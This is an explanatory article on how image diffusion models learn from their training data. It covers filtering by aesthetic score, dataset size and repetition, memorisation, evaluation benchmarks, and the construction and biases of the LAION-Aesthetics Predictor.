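# Training image diffusion models: data quality, data quantity and the effect of keeping only top-rated images

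## What does an image diffusion model learn from its training images?

An image diffusion model is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Its main part is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise, which looks like the static on an old television, and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known early example.

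Image diffusion models need many captioned images, which developers gather mostly from the web. *LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 110 million. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an openly released model, used 208.62 million and counts that as few because several rival developers report billions. An obvious way to get better pictures is to train only on the top-rated images, but whether that works depends on what the model learns from its training images.

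### Training, step by step

Take one image $x$ and its caption $y$. The training program draws an array of random noise $\varepsilon$, the same size as the image, with each value coming from a standard bell curve. It also draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mix is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the caption, and predicts $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from the image to the noise. The program measures the error and adjusts the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the network would make a slightly smaller error on the same input. It repeats this with many batches of images. Liang and colleagues trained their larger model on batches of 2,048 images for 150,000 steps.

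What all this minimises is the flow-matching loss, which *DNA* (2026) sets out in the same convention:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,v_\theta(x_t, t, y) - (\varepsilon - x)\,\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $v_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ for the network's prediction. The double bars with the exponent give the squared size of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over image-caption pairs from the training set, over $t$ and over the noise. (Most current models first compress each image into a smaller array and do the mixing there. The argument stays the same.)

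To generate an image, the program follows the path backwards. It starts at $t=1$ with fresh noise, uses the network to predict the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats these last two steps until $t=0$. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the procedure as a loop of equal steps, only a few lines long.

The loss has no term for beauty or sharpness. A network can lower it only by predicting well on the images it is given.

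### Why the model imitates its data, flaws included

Many different images, each mixed with different noise, could have produced the same $x_t$, so the network cannot determine which image produced it. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average direction over all the candidates. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) states that, under mild conditions, following this average direction from noise to data yields samples from the data distribution.

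That distribution, written $p(x|y)$, describes how often each kind of image occurs among training images with caption $y$. If one in fifty training images captioned "a dog on a beach" is blurred, a model that had learned $p(x|y)$ exactly would produce a blurred image one time in fifty when given that caption. Real outputs follow these proportions only roughly, partly because developers usually add "guidance", a setting at generation time that makes images match the prompt more closely but somewhat less varied.

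A diffusion model that perfectly minimised its loss on a finite training set would only reproduce the training images, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. In practice, networks learn a smoother solution. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), with two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces. Up to a certain point in training, the two models generated nearly identical faces although they had no training image in common, so they must have learned what the sets shared. With further training, their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own model's training set. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that outputs can lean towards training images even before any exact copying begins.

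Watermarks show the same thing outside the laboratory. The picture agency Getty Images overlays a grey band with its name on the images on its websites, and some of those images ended up in the training data of Stable Diffusion. When Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, the technical experts agreed that the model draws what look like Getty watermarks because it trained on images that carried them (England's High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025). Ordinary prompts, such as one user's "photo of two girls hugging", could produce these watermarks.

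The experts also agreed that the chance of a watermark depends on the prompt and on how often the mark occurs in the data, as one would expect of a model of $p(x|y)$. They added that a single watermarked picture, repeated many times, would teach the model that whole picture. To learn the mark by itself, the model probably had to be trained on many different pictures containing it, with many different captions. Liang and colleagues found that their models trained on unfiltered data sometimes left blank strips along the edges of a picture, a less well-known flaw that they trace to training images with very little in them.

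### Filtering changes the distribution

Filtering means removing from the training set every image that fails a threshold on one or more scores. The loss keeps its form, but the average now runs over fewer images. With $s(x)$ for the score of an image and $c$ for the threshold, the model now learns

$$q(x|y) = \begin{cases} p(x|y)\,/\,Z(y) & \text{if } s(x) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

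where $Z(y)$ is the fraction of images with caption $y$ that pass. Dividing by it just makes the probabilities add up to one.

For a common subject this is what the builder wants, because the filter removes the bad pictures and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. But $Z(y)$ differs between subjects, while the threshold is the same for all of them. Suppose 60% of dog pictures pass, but only 5% of pictures of a deep-sea fish known mainly from murky submarine footage. A million dog pictures become 600,000, and a thousand fish pictures become 50, so the ratio of dog pictures to fish pictures rises from a thousand to one to twelve thousand to one. The 50 remaining fish pictures are also untypical, perhaps all taken in aquariums. If no fish picture passes, $Z(y)$ is zero and $q(x|y)$ is undefined, so the network's response to a prompt for the fish depends on what it learned from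 related captions. The filter has reduced the set's coverage, which is the number of subjects, styles and rare concepts that the training images contain.

*LACON* offers at best suggestive evidence of how large this loss is in a real collection. Liang and colleagues filtered images on five scores at once: predicted visual appeal (the aesthetic score), watermark probability, sharpness, information content and brightness. Their strictest thresholds kept about 5% of the images and their loosest about 80%. A model trained on a 65% subset did visibly worse on morpho butterflies and mineral terraces than one trained on all the images with the scores as an extra input. But the comparison uses only a handful of pictures, and nobody counted how many butterflies the filter had removed. The two models also differed in the extra input as well as in the data.

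Scores are also only estimates. Stable Diffusion 1.2 continued training on images that a program had rated less than 50% likely to carry a watermark. One expert before the High Court of Justice still expected watermarks to appear in its output, because even the best filter misses some.

### What "quality" and "quantity" can mean

"Data quality" can mean several things. An image can be sharp and free of defects, or it can be attractive, and a sharp photograph of a car park may not be attractive. Both properties depend only on the image, so a score $s(x)$ can try to capture them. Caption accuracy depends on the image and the text together, so a program given only the image cannot assess it. Duplication is a property of the whole dataset, so a superb photograph that appears a thousand times is a problem however high its score.

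*Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that a model is unlikely to learn anything its training captions never describe, and that it inherits the errors of captioning programs, which miscount objects and misjudge where things are. In the paper's main data experiment, adding 21.62 million curated images to 187 million public ones raised the model's score on a recent benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench, from 48.45 to 53.65. The curated images had a planned spread of subjects and deliberate weighting, and the paper faults the public data for shallow captions, factual errors and duplicates. Any of these differences in quality could have produced the gain, so the result doesn't support choosing images by their looks.

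Quantity is ambiguous too. It can mean the number of distinct images, the number of passes over them, or the length of training. One equation ties these together:

distinct images × passes = training steps × batch size

Liang and colleagues' training run of 150,000 steps, with 2,048 images per step, uses about 307 million image views. That is roughly 2.8 passes over the full 110 million images, or about 56 passes over a 5% subset. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered set with equal compute therefore changes both which images are used in training and how often each one is repeated, with each image in the 5% subset used twenty times as often.

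Distinct images and repeated views affect training differently. Bonnaire and colleagues trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 thumbnail-sized greyscale images of faces. The models produced good samples after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the set. They began copying training images after roughly 300 steps per distinct image, so doubling the set doubled the delay. Larger sets still delayed copying when the researchers showed every image the same number of times.

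The experts in the Getty case named duplication as the most likely main cause of copying. This probably doesn't contradict Bonnaire and colleagues, who were explaining when a model starts to copy a small set in general. The experts were explaining why a model trained on a huge collection reproduces one particular picture, and they cited a study that found this with 200 to 3,000 duplicates.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

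Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training, the long first stage, starts with random weights and uses millions to billions of captioned images. Fine-tuning is a short later stage that adjusts the pre-trained weights on a smaller, selected set of images. Pre-training in *LACON* took 150,000 steps, followed by 20,000 steps of fine-tuning at a higher resolution.

A builder can filter out images before pre-training, so that the network never trains on them, or only before fine-tuning, when they have already shaped the weights and their influence may survive. This is a problem when the influence is unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning the Boogu model on a large, high-quality Chinese set did not fully remove its tendency to draw Western faces and streets.

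### How researchers measure the result

Four measures recur in this literature. All of them can miss a loss of variety.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a batch of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the generated ($g$) and reference ($r$) lists:

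$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have identical statistics. The score depends heavily on the reference set. Liang and colleagues used MJHQ-30K, a collection of 30,000 pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial generator known for its polished look, so a low FID in their tables partly reflects resemblance to Midjourney's pictures. The covariance term measures variation across all prompts together. A model that drew the same dog for every dog prompt and the same house for every house prompt could therefore still score well, because its images would vary from one subject to another.

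GenEval tests whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. It has 553 short prompts covering six skills, such as counting, colour and position, and an object detector marks the pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked it against over 23,000 human judgements. For models from 2022 and 2023, the automatic score was within about three points of the human one. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 17.7 points too low, an error much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often announce. *EPIC* (2026) reports that an audit with GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs and makes mistakes on unusual views, so the test may penalise a model for drawing a dining table from an odd angle.

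DPG (DPG-Bench) tests something similar with 1,065 long, detailed prompts, and scores each picture using a model that answers questions about it. *DynEval* (2026) shows cases in which DPG scores the content wrongly. DPG scores can also differ from human preferences. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the favourite of human voters among six models compared in *Boogu-Image-0.1*, scores 85.98 on DPG, below the older Qwen-Image at 88.32. Neither GenEval nor DPG is a good measure of whether a picture is attractive.

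In the Boogu team's version of side-by-side human judgement, a voter sees two pictures for the same prompt without knowing which model made which, and picks one or declares a tie. A statistical model then turns the votes into a ranking. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that conclusions shift with the choice of prompts and rating task. Each model also makes only one picture per prompt, so a voter who likes a golden-lit portrait can't tell whether the model would produce much the same portrait the next fifty times.

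Seeing that takes a separate measurement, so *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for such tests, treats quality, variety and agreement with the prompt separately. Variety comes in two forms. Default variety is how much a model's pictures differ from one another when the prompt leaves the choice open, and testing it takes many pictures per prompt. Range on request is how many styles and moods the model can produce when the prompt names them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that variety is considerably harder to evaluate than quality and that most benchmarks neglect it. The paper's own benchmark has 3,200 prompts that specify identities, styles, layouts and lighting, so it tests range on request. A model could pass it and still lack default variety, for example by producing the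 same face every time the prompt is "a portrait of a woman".

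## How many images does a model need, and when does adding more stop helping?

A model can learn to follow ordinary prompts from about a million distinct images if the captions describe them well. Beyond that, scores on the standard tests rise slowly. More images can still add subjects and styles that those tests do not cover, and they delay the point at which the model starts copying its training images. They do not make up for captions that leave out most of what is in a picture.

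### How much training a network can use

With a fixed amount of computing power, a builder can train a large network briefly or a smaller one for longer. Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Abra*, looked for the best balance by training six models with between 60 million and 2 billion parameters (another word for weights). They counted data in image tokens, the patches into which a network divides a picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels makes 1,024 tokens. The best balance was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. For a network with 2 billion parameters, that comes to

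$$\frac{200 \times 2\ \text{billion}}{1{,}024} \approx 390\ \text{million image views}$$

These figures include repeat views of the same image. The team had 100 million images, so its largest model needed nearly four passes over the collection to reach the best balance.

When the right balance is unclear, a smaller network with more data is the safer choice. For the same computing power, doubling the recommended data per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5%, whereas networks that were too large for their data did far worse. Larger pictures contain more tokens, so a model needs fewer pictures. For a network with 500 million parameters, the team's estimates work out to about 320 million image views at 256 by 256 pixels and 54 million at 768 by 768.

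The best balance between more data and a larger network also depends on the measure. Chickering and colleagues found that extra computing power was best used mostly for more data when they judged their models by FID, but mostly for a larger network when they judged by CLIPScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the prompt.

### What extra images add

*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon, 2024) was an early large study of how many of those views should be of different images. The researchers trained networks with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters for up to 600,000 steps of 2,048 images each. They started with a billion image-text pairs from the web and used automatic filters to remove duplicates, small images, sexual content and images with low aesthetic scores, which left 250 million. They also had a separate cleaned collection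 of about 360 million. Their main measure was TIFA, in which a program answers questions about whether each generated picture contains what the prompt described.

Filtering the billion pairs down to 250 million left the TIFA score about the same, and the average aesthetic score of the generated pictures rose from 5.07 to 5.20. The number of different nouns in the captions fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million. Many of the lost nouns were probably misspellings and product names. If real subjects were lost too, the TIFA score could hardly have reflected it, because the test's 4,081 prompts cover only about 4,550 distinct elements.

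Adding the second collection did help. With all 610 million images, the network design of SDXL (a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion) reached a TIFA score of 0.82 in 100,000 steps, 2.5 times faster than with the 250 million alone. But the larger set also came with extra machine-written captions, so the speedup can't be attributed to the added images alone.

Li and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of their cleaned sets:

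$$S = 0.64\,D^{0.03}$$

Here $S$ is the TIFA score and $D$ is the number of image-noun pairs, in millions. An image whose captions contain seven different nouns counts as seven pairs. Doubling $D$ raises the score by about 2% (a factor of $2^{0.03}$). Going from the filtered set's 1.8 billion pairs to the combined set's 7.3 billion raises the predicted score from 0.80 to 0.84. The curve is based on only a few collections, so it is more reliable as a summary of those collections than as a general rule.

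The raw billion images had 7.1 billion pairs, almost as many as the combined set, but the model trained on them did much worse. This is the main evidence for the study's conclusion that quality and diversity matter more than size alone. The combined set had both cleaner images and fuller captions, and the study doesn't report how much each contributed.

A more recent study, *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gives cleaner evidence on diversity. The team ran more than 300 controlled experiments at Princeton, most of them with 168 million images from twelve public collections. A single collection, mostly of amateur photographs, supplied 98 million of these. When the team drew equally from all twelve collections, the DPG score rose from 84.66 to 85.14, and the score on a test of written text inside pictures rose from 0.211 to 0.335. Both rose again, to 85.56 and 0.384, when the team dropped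 a collection of wildlife photographs. Those photographs may still help a model draw particular species, which general tests rarely cover.

A large number of images can't replace the right kind, and this is clearest when models draw text. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model on each collection. All of them were poor at drawing text except the one trained on TextAtlas, a set made for that purpose.

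### A model trained on 1.2 million images

In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how little data a text-to-image model could manage with. They trained several kinds of network only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs sorted into a thousand categories for training image-recognition programs. ImageNet has category labels but no captions, so they used a program to write a detailed description of every picture.

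Most of the models worked on compressed images. The team tracked two of these, and both began to get worse after about 200,000 training steps. To counter this, the team made new training images from the existing ones. Their most successful method, CutMix, pastes a small copy of one image onto an image from another category, and a program then captions the result. They used these composites only at high noise levels, where the pasted edges disappear, so that the model wouldn't learn to draw them.

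CutMix delayed or prevented the decline. It also raised one network's GenEval score from 0.51 to 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a large gain on prompts that name two objects. Most pictures in the set show a single object, so the composites supplied combinations that it lacked. But they also sometimes led the model to draw two separate pictures with a visible seam between them when a prompt joined unrelated things. A network that worked directly on pixels had not declined without CutMix, and its score fell slightly with it, from 0.54 to 0.50.

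Larger networks did not follow prompts better. Three sizes of the best network scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61, and the team suspects that the smallest had already learned from ImageNet most of what it could about combining objects.

The final model had about a billion parameters. The team compared it with well-known models:

| Model | Training images | GenEval | GenEval, counting only | DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
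| SDXL | over 5 billion | 0.55 | 0.39 | 74.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | over 1 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| FLUX-dev | not given | 0.67 | 0.79 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet model | 1.2 million | 0.67 | 0.47 | 81.2 |

The ImageNet model beat SDXL on both GenEval and DPG with less than a thousandth as many training images. Some of the lead comes from also giving the model several predicted human ratings of each image during training, though a smaller model trained without those ratings still scored 0.63 on GenEval. The paper's first version reported a much smaller lead over SDXL, of 2 points on GenEval and 5 on DPG. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images, because SDXL is an older design that learned from different captions.

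The ImageNet model has a lower aesthetic score than SDXL (5.77 against 5.94), but it scores better on two of three programs that predict human preference.

The experiment also shows what such a small training set leaves out. The models trained on it are worse than the newer models at producing the requested number of objects. ImageNet has no category for people, who appear only incidentally in pictures of other things. Degeorge and colleagues also measured the share of photographs in a reference set that had a generated picture close to them. For one of their networks, trained without CutMix, the share was 72% for ImageNet photographs but only 29% for photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the network produced nothing close to many ordinary scenes.

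More images would probably have helped. Degeorge and colleagues list an earlier model that also received predicted ratings in training but learned from 18 million images. It scored 0.75 on GenEval with less than a third of the parameters. The comparison is far from controlled, but it suggests that adding images still helps beyond a million.

### Better captions without new images

Data quality includes how accurate and detailed the captions are, which is separate from how the images look. In the ImageNet experiment, accurate, detailed captions mattered more than anything else. One network scored 0.11 on GenEval when trained on captions that read "An image of" followed by the category name, and 0.55 when trained on detailed captions for the same images.

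Detailed captions let a network learn more words from the same images, because the training loss rewards averaging over all the images that fit a caption. "An image of a golden retriever" fits dogs on grass, dogs on sofas and dogs beside children, so the network has to average over all of these and never learns which part of the picture the word "grass" refers to. Worse, if most of the dogs are on grass, it may learn grass as part of what "golden retriever" means. A caption that mentions the grass rules out the sofas and links the word to something visible.

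Li and colleagues had tested this on a larger scale. A program wrote five short captions for each of their 250 million images, and during training one of these replaced the original web caption half the time. The TIFA score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, rose from 0.810 to 0.835, about as much as their fitted curve would predict from more than doubling the data. A program that predicts human preference also scored the pictures higher. FID, which measures how closely the pictures resemble real photographs, got slightly worse, from 17.9 to 18.9.

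Newer models use much longer captions. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to describe 800 million images in about 109 words each. It also trained three small models on the same 130 million images, using brief captions, detailed captions or an equal mixture of the two. The model trained only on detailed captions did best on GenEval.

Zeng and colleagues found that their model trained only on long captions did poorly on GenEval's short prompts, scoring 0.17, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. Repeating each short prompt twelve times raised the first model's score to 0.49, so much of the problem was that the prompts were shorter than any caption in its training data. When a language model expanded each prompt into a paragraph, the long-caption model reached 0.73 and the short-caption model 0.60. Long captions are therefore the better choice as long as something lengthens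 the user's prompt. Current image generators commonly include such a step, and Degeorge and colleagues used one in their GenEval tests. This makes models harder to compare, because a score may partly reflect the program that rewrote the prompt.

### What happens when images repeat

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of repeating images during training, using the larger version of ImageNet, which has 13.7 million images. Each run lasted 500,000 steps of 512 images, for a total of 256 million views, or about 19 passes over the full set. They then trained on random subsets for the same number of steps. With 0.4 million images, each used about 640 times, the scores fell only slightly, and they fell even less when every image had five different captions. But with 0.1 million images, each used about 2,560 times, the scores fell substantially.

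This is hard to reconcile with the decline that Degeorge and colleagues saw after 200,000 steps with three times as many images. The two teams used different networks, image compressors and captions, any of which could explain the different results. The safest reading is that diffusion models can tolerate hundreds of repetitions, but only in some set-ups.

Older research on CLIP-type models, rather than diffusion models, suggests much stricter limits. CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match, and it learns by telling true pairs from false ones. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP-type models on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs and on filtered parts of it. They used "quality" to mean mainly that the caption matched the image, not that the image was attractive.

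One comparison used a popular filter that kept about 10% of the pool. After 128 million views, the model trained on the filtered pairs was 7.5 percentage points more accurate, on average over 18 tasks, than the model trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million views, the model trained on the whole pool was ahead. By then it had seen each pair three or four times, while the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each of its pairs around 35 times.

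Goyal and colleagues call this the quality-quantity trade-off. They begin with a standard curve for the error $y$ after $n$ samples:

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

The constant $d$ is the error that no amount of data removes, $a$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a negative number that describes how useful the data are. The further $b$ is below zero, the faster the error falls. For the best tenth of the pool $b$ was about −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth about −0.10. The researchers then assume that the usefulness of a sample shrinks each time the model sees it again:

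$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier views, and $\tau$ is the number of repetitions it takes for $b$ to halve. If $\tau$ were 4.5, for example, $b$ for the best tenth would shrink from −0.18 to about −0.097 by the fifth view, and the best tenth would then be slightly less useful than the fourth-best tenth is on first view. In the actual experiments, the best tenth also fell behind after about four passes.

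How strictly to filter therefore depends on how long the model will train. According to the fitted curves, keeping the top 10% gave the best ImageNet accuracy for up to 100 million views, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These thresholds are for a pool of 128 million pairs, and the researchers expect them to shift in larger pools.

Diffusion models probably get more out of repeated images because the noise and its amount change each time the model sees an image. Experiments on text suggest the same for diffusion language models, which learn to restore damaged text instead of predicting the next word. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to about 100 passes in these models, compared with about four in ordinary language models. *Diffusion Language Models are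 Super Data Learners* (2025) found that they eventually overfit, meaning they get better on their training data and worse on anything else. Overfitting starts later with more distinct data and sooner with a larger network.

Goyal and colleagues argue that a filter's strictness should depend on the length of training, and this may well hold for image diffusion models too. But with these models, repetition seems to become harmful only after many more passes through the data. Even the strictest filter in *LACON* led to only about 56 passes, far fewer than the 640 that did little harm in the Princeton experiment. A model trained on a strictly filtered set is therefore more likely to be harmed by missing subjects than by repetition. The Princeton subsets were random, so they kept common and rare subjects in roughly their original proportions, which a filter based on ratings may not do.

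### When copying begins

Researchers check whether a model has begun to reproduce its training images by searching the training set for near matches to the generated pictures. Prompt-following tests don't detect this copying. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) applied the search to networks trained on sets of different sizes. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the pictures from the model with the largest set and 100% of those from models with the smallest sets. The delay before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on part of LAION, a large public collection of web images, produced the same pattern.

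One explanation, from *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, is that a network has to learn a separate sharp peak of probability around every image to copy its training set, so more images mean more peaks to fit. In a simplified mathematical model, the number of training steps this takes hardly depends on the batch size, so showing each image more often within the same number of steps makes little difference.

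Bonnaire and colleagues found that models began to copy training images after roughly 300 steps per distinct image. At that rate, a model trained on the full *LACON* collection would begin to copy after 33 billion steps, about 200,000 times as many as it was trained for. The rate comes from small networks and thumbnail-sized faces, so it could be badly wrong for a large model, but the margin is very wide. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) concludes that models trained on huge collections seldom copy largely because nobody trains them for long enough.

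The same figures suggest a minimum of about 330 images for faces. The model took about 100,000 steps to generate good faces, and with fewer images it would start copying its training images before then. A model that generates realistic pictures of any subject would need far more images, though nobody has measured how many.

Both *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* and Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger networks produce better pictures but begin to copy training images sooner. A builder who moves to a larger network without adding images therefore has less time before copying begins, and may need to stop training earlier.

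Duplicates undo the protection that a large set gives. In a run with 2.8 passes over the set, the network trains on an ordinary image about three times, but on an image with a thousand copies about 2,800 times. The duplicated image also counts a thousand times in the average that the network learns to predict, so predictions for similar inputs lean towards it. Removing the extra copies barely reduces the set's coverage, so deduplication is one of the few kinds of filtering with little downside.

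The web contains resized, cropped and recompressed copies of the same photograph, which are harder to find than exact copies. *Lens* used a CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers, compared the lists, and treated two images as near-duplicates if their similarity was above 0.985, where 1 is the maximum. A much lower threshold would catch more altered copies, but it would also remove some different photographs of the same subject.

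Even without duplicates, a model is more likely to copy some training images than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data in which every training example was unique. The models copied typical examples, which shared many features with the rest of the set, earlier than rare ones. If the same is true of photographs, a model is more likely to reproduce a standard picture of a sunset over the sea than an unusual one, even if each occurs only once.

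## How does an image get a quality rating?

Keeping only the top-rated images requires a rating for every image, and nobody can rate billions of images by hand. Developers therefore collect human ratings for a small sample, train a program to predict those ratings, and run it on the whole collection. The top-rated images are the ones with the highest predicted ratings, and these predictions depend on which images people rated, who those people were and what they were asked to judge.

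### Inside the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The best-known program of this kind is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It predicts the score, between 1 and 10, that people would give a picture when asked how much they like it (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-AESTHETICS*). LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to pick out the attractive images in its web collection.

The predictor first uses a CLIP model to turn the image into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so images that people would describe in similar words tend to get similar embeddings. A small network then turns the embedding into a score.

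The small network is even simpler than it looks. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows that it scales the embedding to length 1 and passes it through five layers. Neural networks normally have a non-linear step between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero, but this code leaves those steps out. Five linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum:

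$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

Here $e(x)$ is the scaled embedding of image $x$, $w$ is a list of 768 fixed weights, and $b$ is a constant. Since every embedding has the same length, the score depends only on the angle between $e(x)$ and $w$. The direction of $w$ in CLIP's space stands for "attractive", and an image scores higher the closer its embedding is to that direction.

This lets the predictor rate billions of images with little compute, but it also makes the ratings crude. The subject of a picture affects its embedding, so a sunset may score well largely because it is a sunset. The predictor can't learn that soft focus suits a portrait but spoils a product photograph unless CLIP's embedding already separates the two cases. It also rates fine detail poorly, because the input to this version of CLIP is only 224 by 224 pixels.

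Schuhmann also tried networks with non-linear steps, and some predicted the human ratings slightly more accurately. But he chose the linear version because he preferred the look of the images it ranked highest.

### Where the ratings came from

The first version of the predictor was trained on only 5,000 rated images, all AI-generated. The second version, which became standard, was trained on data from three sources. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed the history of both versions from code, documentation and an unlisted video by Schuhmann.

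The largest source is AVA, a set of photographs from dpchallenge.com, where photographers enter themed contests and score each other's entries. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012, *AVA*). The second source, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, contains pictures that volunteers generated with early AI models and then rated. The third, LAION-Logos, contains logos from the web, which Schuhmann added so that the predictor could judge pictures with lettering.

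| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

(Schuhmann gives a lower figure for the logos, 15,000.) Most images in the second and third sources have only one rating.

Schuhmann included each source once and averaged the ratings for each image. AVA accounts for over 99% of the individual votes but only about 60% of the images. One volunteer's opinion of an AI-generated picture therefore counts as much in training as the average of 210 photographers' votes, though it is far less precise. If votes on a picture typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is about 0.1 for the average of 210 votes and 1.5 for a single vote.

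Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over 146,000 images, but tastes that the raters share do not. Taylor and colleagues report that the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated pictures. The dataset's documentation warns that its raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, who leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

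### Why the ratings do not mix well

Voters in a photography contest judge how good an entry is for its theme. The volunteers who rated AI-generated pictures and logos judged each one on its own. A 5 from a contest voter therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a 5 from a volunteer, but the predictor learned from both as if it did.

The themes also affect the scores. Murray and colleagues found that average contest scores cluster around 5.5, the middle of the scale, but "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among the lowest-scoring contests, with averages of about 4.8. It seems more likely that voters give lower scores to unpleasant subjects than that photographers take worse pictures of them. The predictor receives the photograph without its theme, so, as Taylor and colleagues point out, its ratings may reflect a picture's mood rather than its quality.

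The merged scale has another problem at its ends. An average of 210 votes is rarely extreme, and 99.77% of the AVA photographs have averages between 2 and 8, but a single volunteer can easily give a picture a 10. So nearly all the training examples with scores above 8 probably came from the AI-generated pictures and the logos. This would push the predictor towards giving such pictures its highest scores.

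Averaging also hides disagreement. One AVA photograph, entered in a contest called "Faceless", had an average score of 5.46 but an unusually wide spread of votes. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others found it rude. The predictor learned from it as if everyone had found it mediocre. Among photographs with similar averages, Murray and colleagues found that those with a wide spread of votes more often had an unusual style or subject.

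Any filter based on average ratings puts divisive pictures at a disadvantage. Suppose 60% of voters give a strange photograph a 9 and the other 40% give it a 2. Its average is 6.2, so it fails a threshold of 6.5. A pleasant photograph that everyone gives a 7 passes, although most voters liked the strange one better.

### How many images pass

Schuhmann ran the predictor on 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions and released six subsets, each with a different minimum score. Each subset contains all the subsets with higher minimums.

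| Minimum score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion used the subset with scores of 5 or more. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 98% of those images, and raising it again to 6.5 removes 95% of what is left. If the predictor marks gloomy pictures down by half a point, that penalty may matter little at a threshold of 4.5 but could remove almost all of them at 6.5.

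### Newer scorers

In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky acknowledged that the three datasets of ratings LAION used were limited, and announced that a network of volunteers would rate more images. But Taylor and colleagues note that LAION had not released a new predictor by January 2026. Other developers have since built their own scorers, and usually combine several.

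The simplest quality ratings measure physical properties or detect defects. For example, Liang and colleagues scored images from 0 to 8 on entropy, a measure of how much information an image contains. On the usual definition, a blank picture scores 0 and one that uses all 256 levels of brightness equally scores 8. Random static would also score close to 8, so entropy can help find empty pictures but not choose good ones. Liang and colleagues also used a sharpness measure that can exceed a million, and they treat everything above 3,000 as equally sharp.

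Defect detectors look for specific faults such as watermarks. People can usually agree on whether a picture has a watermark, so the detectors' results are easier to check than a score for beauty. An image with a fault can still be used for training. Liang and colleagues describe how the developers of Seedream, an image generator from ByteDance, train detectors to find the faulty part of an image and leave only that part out of the training calculation.

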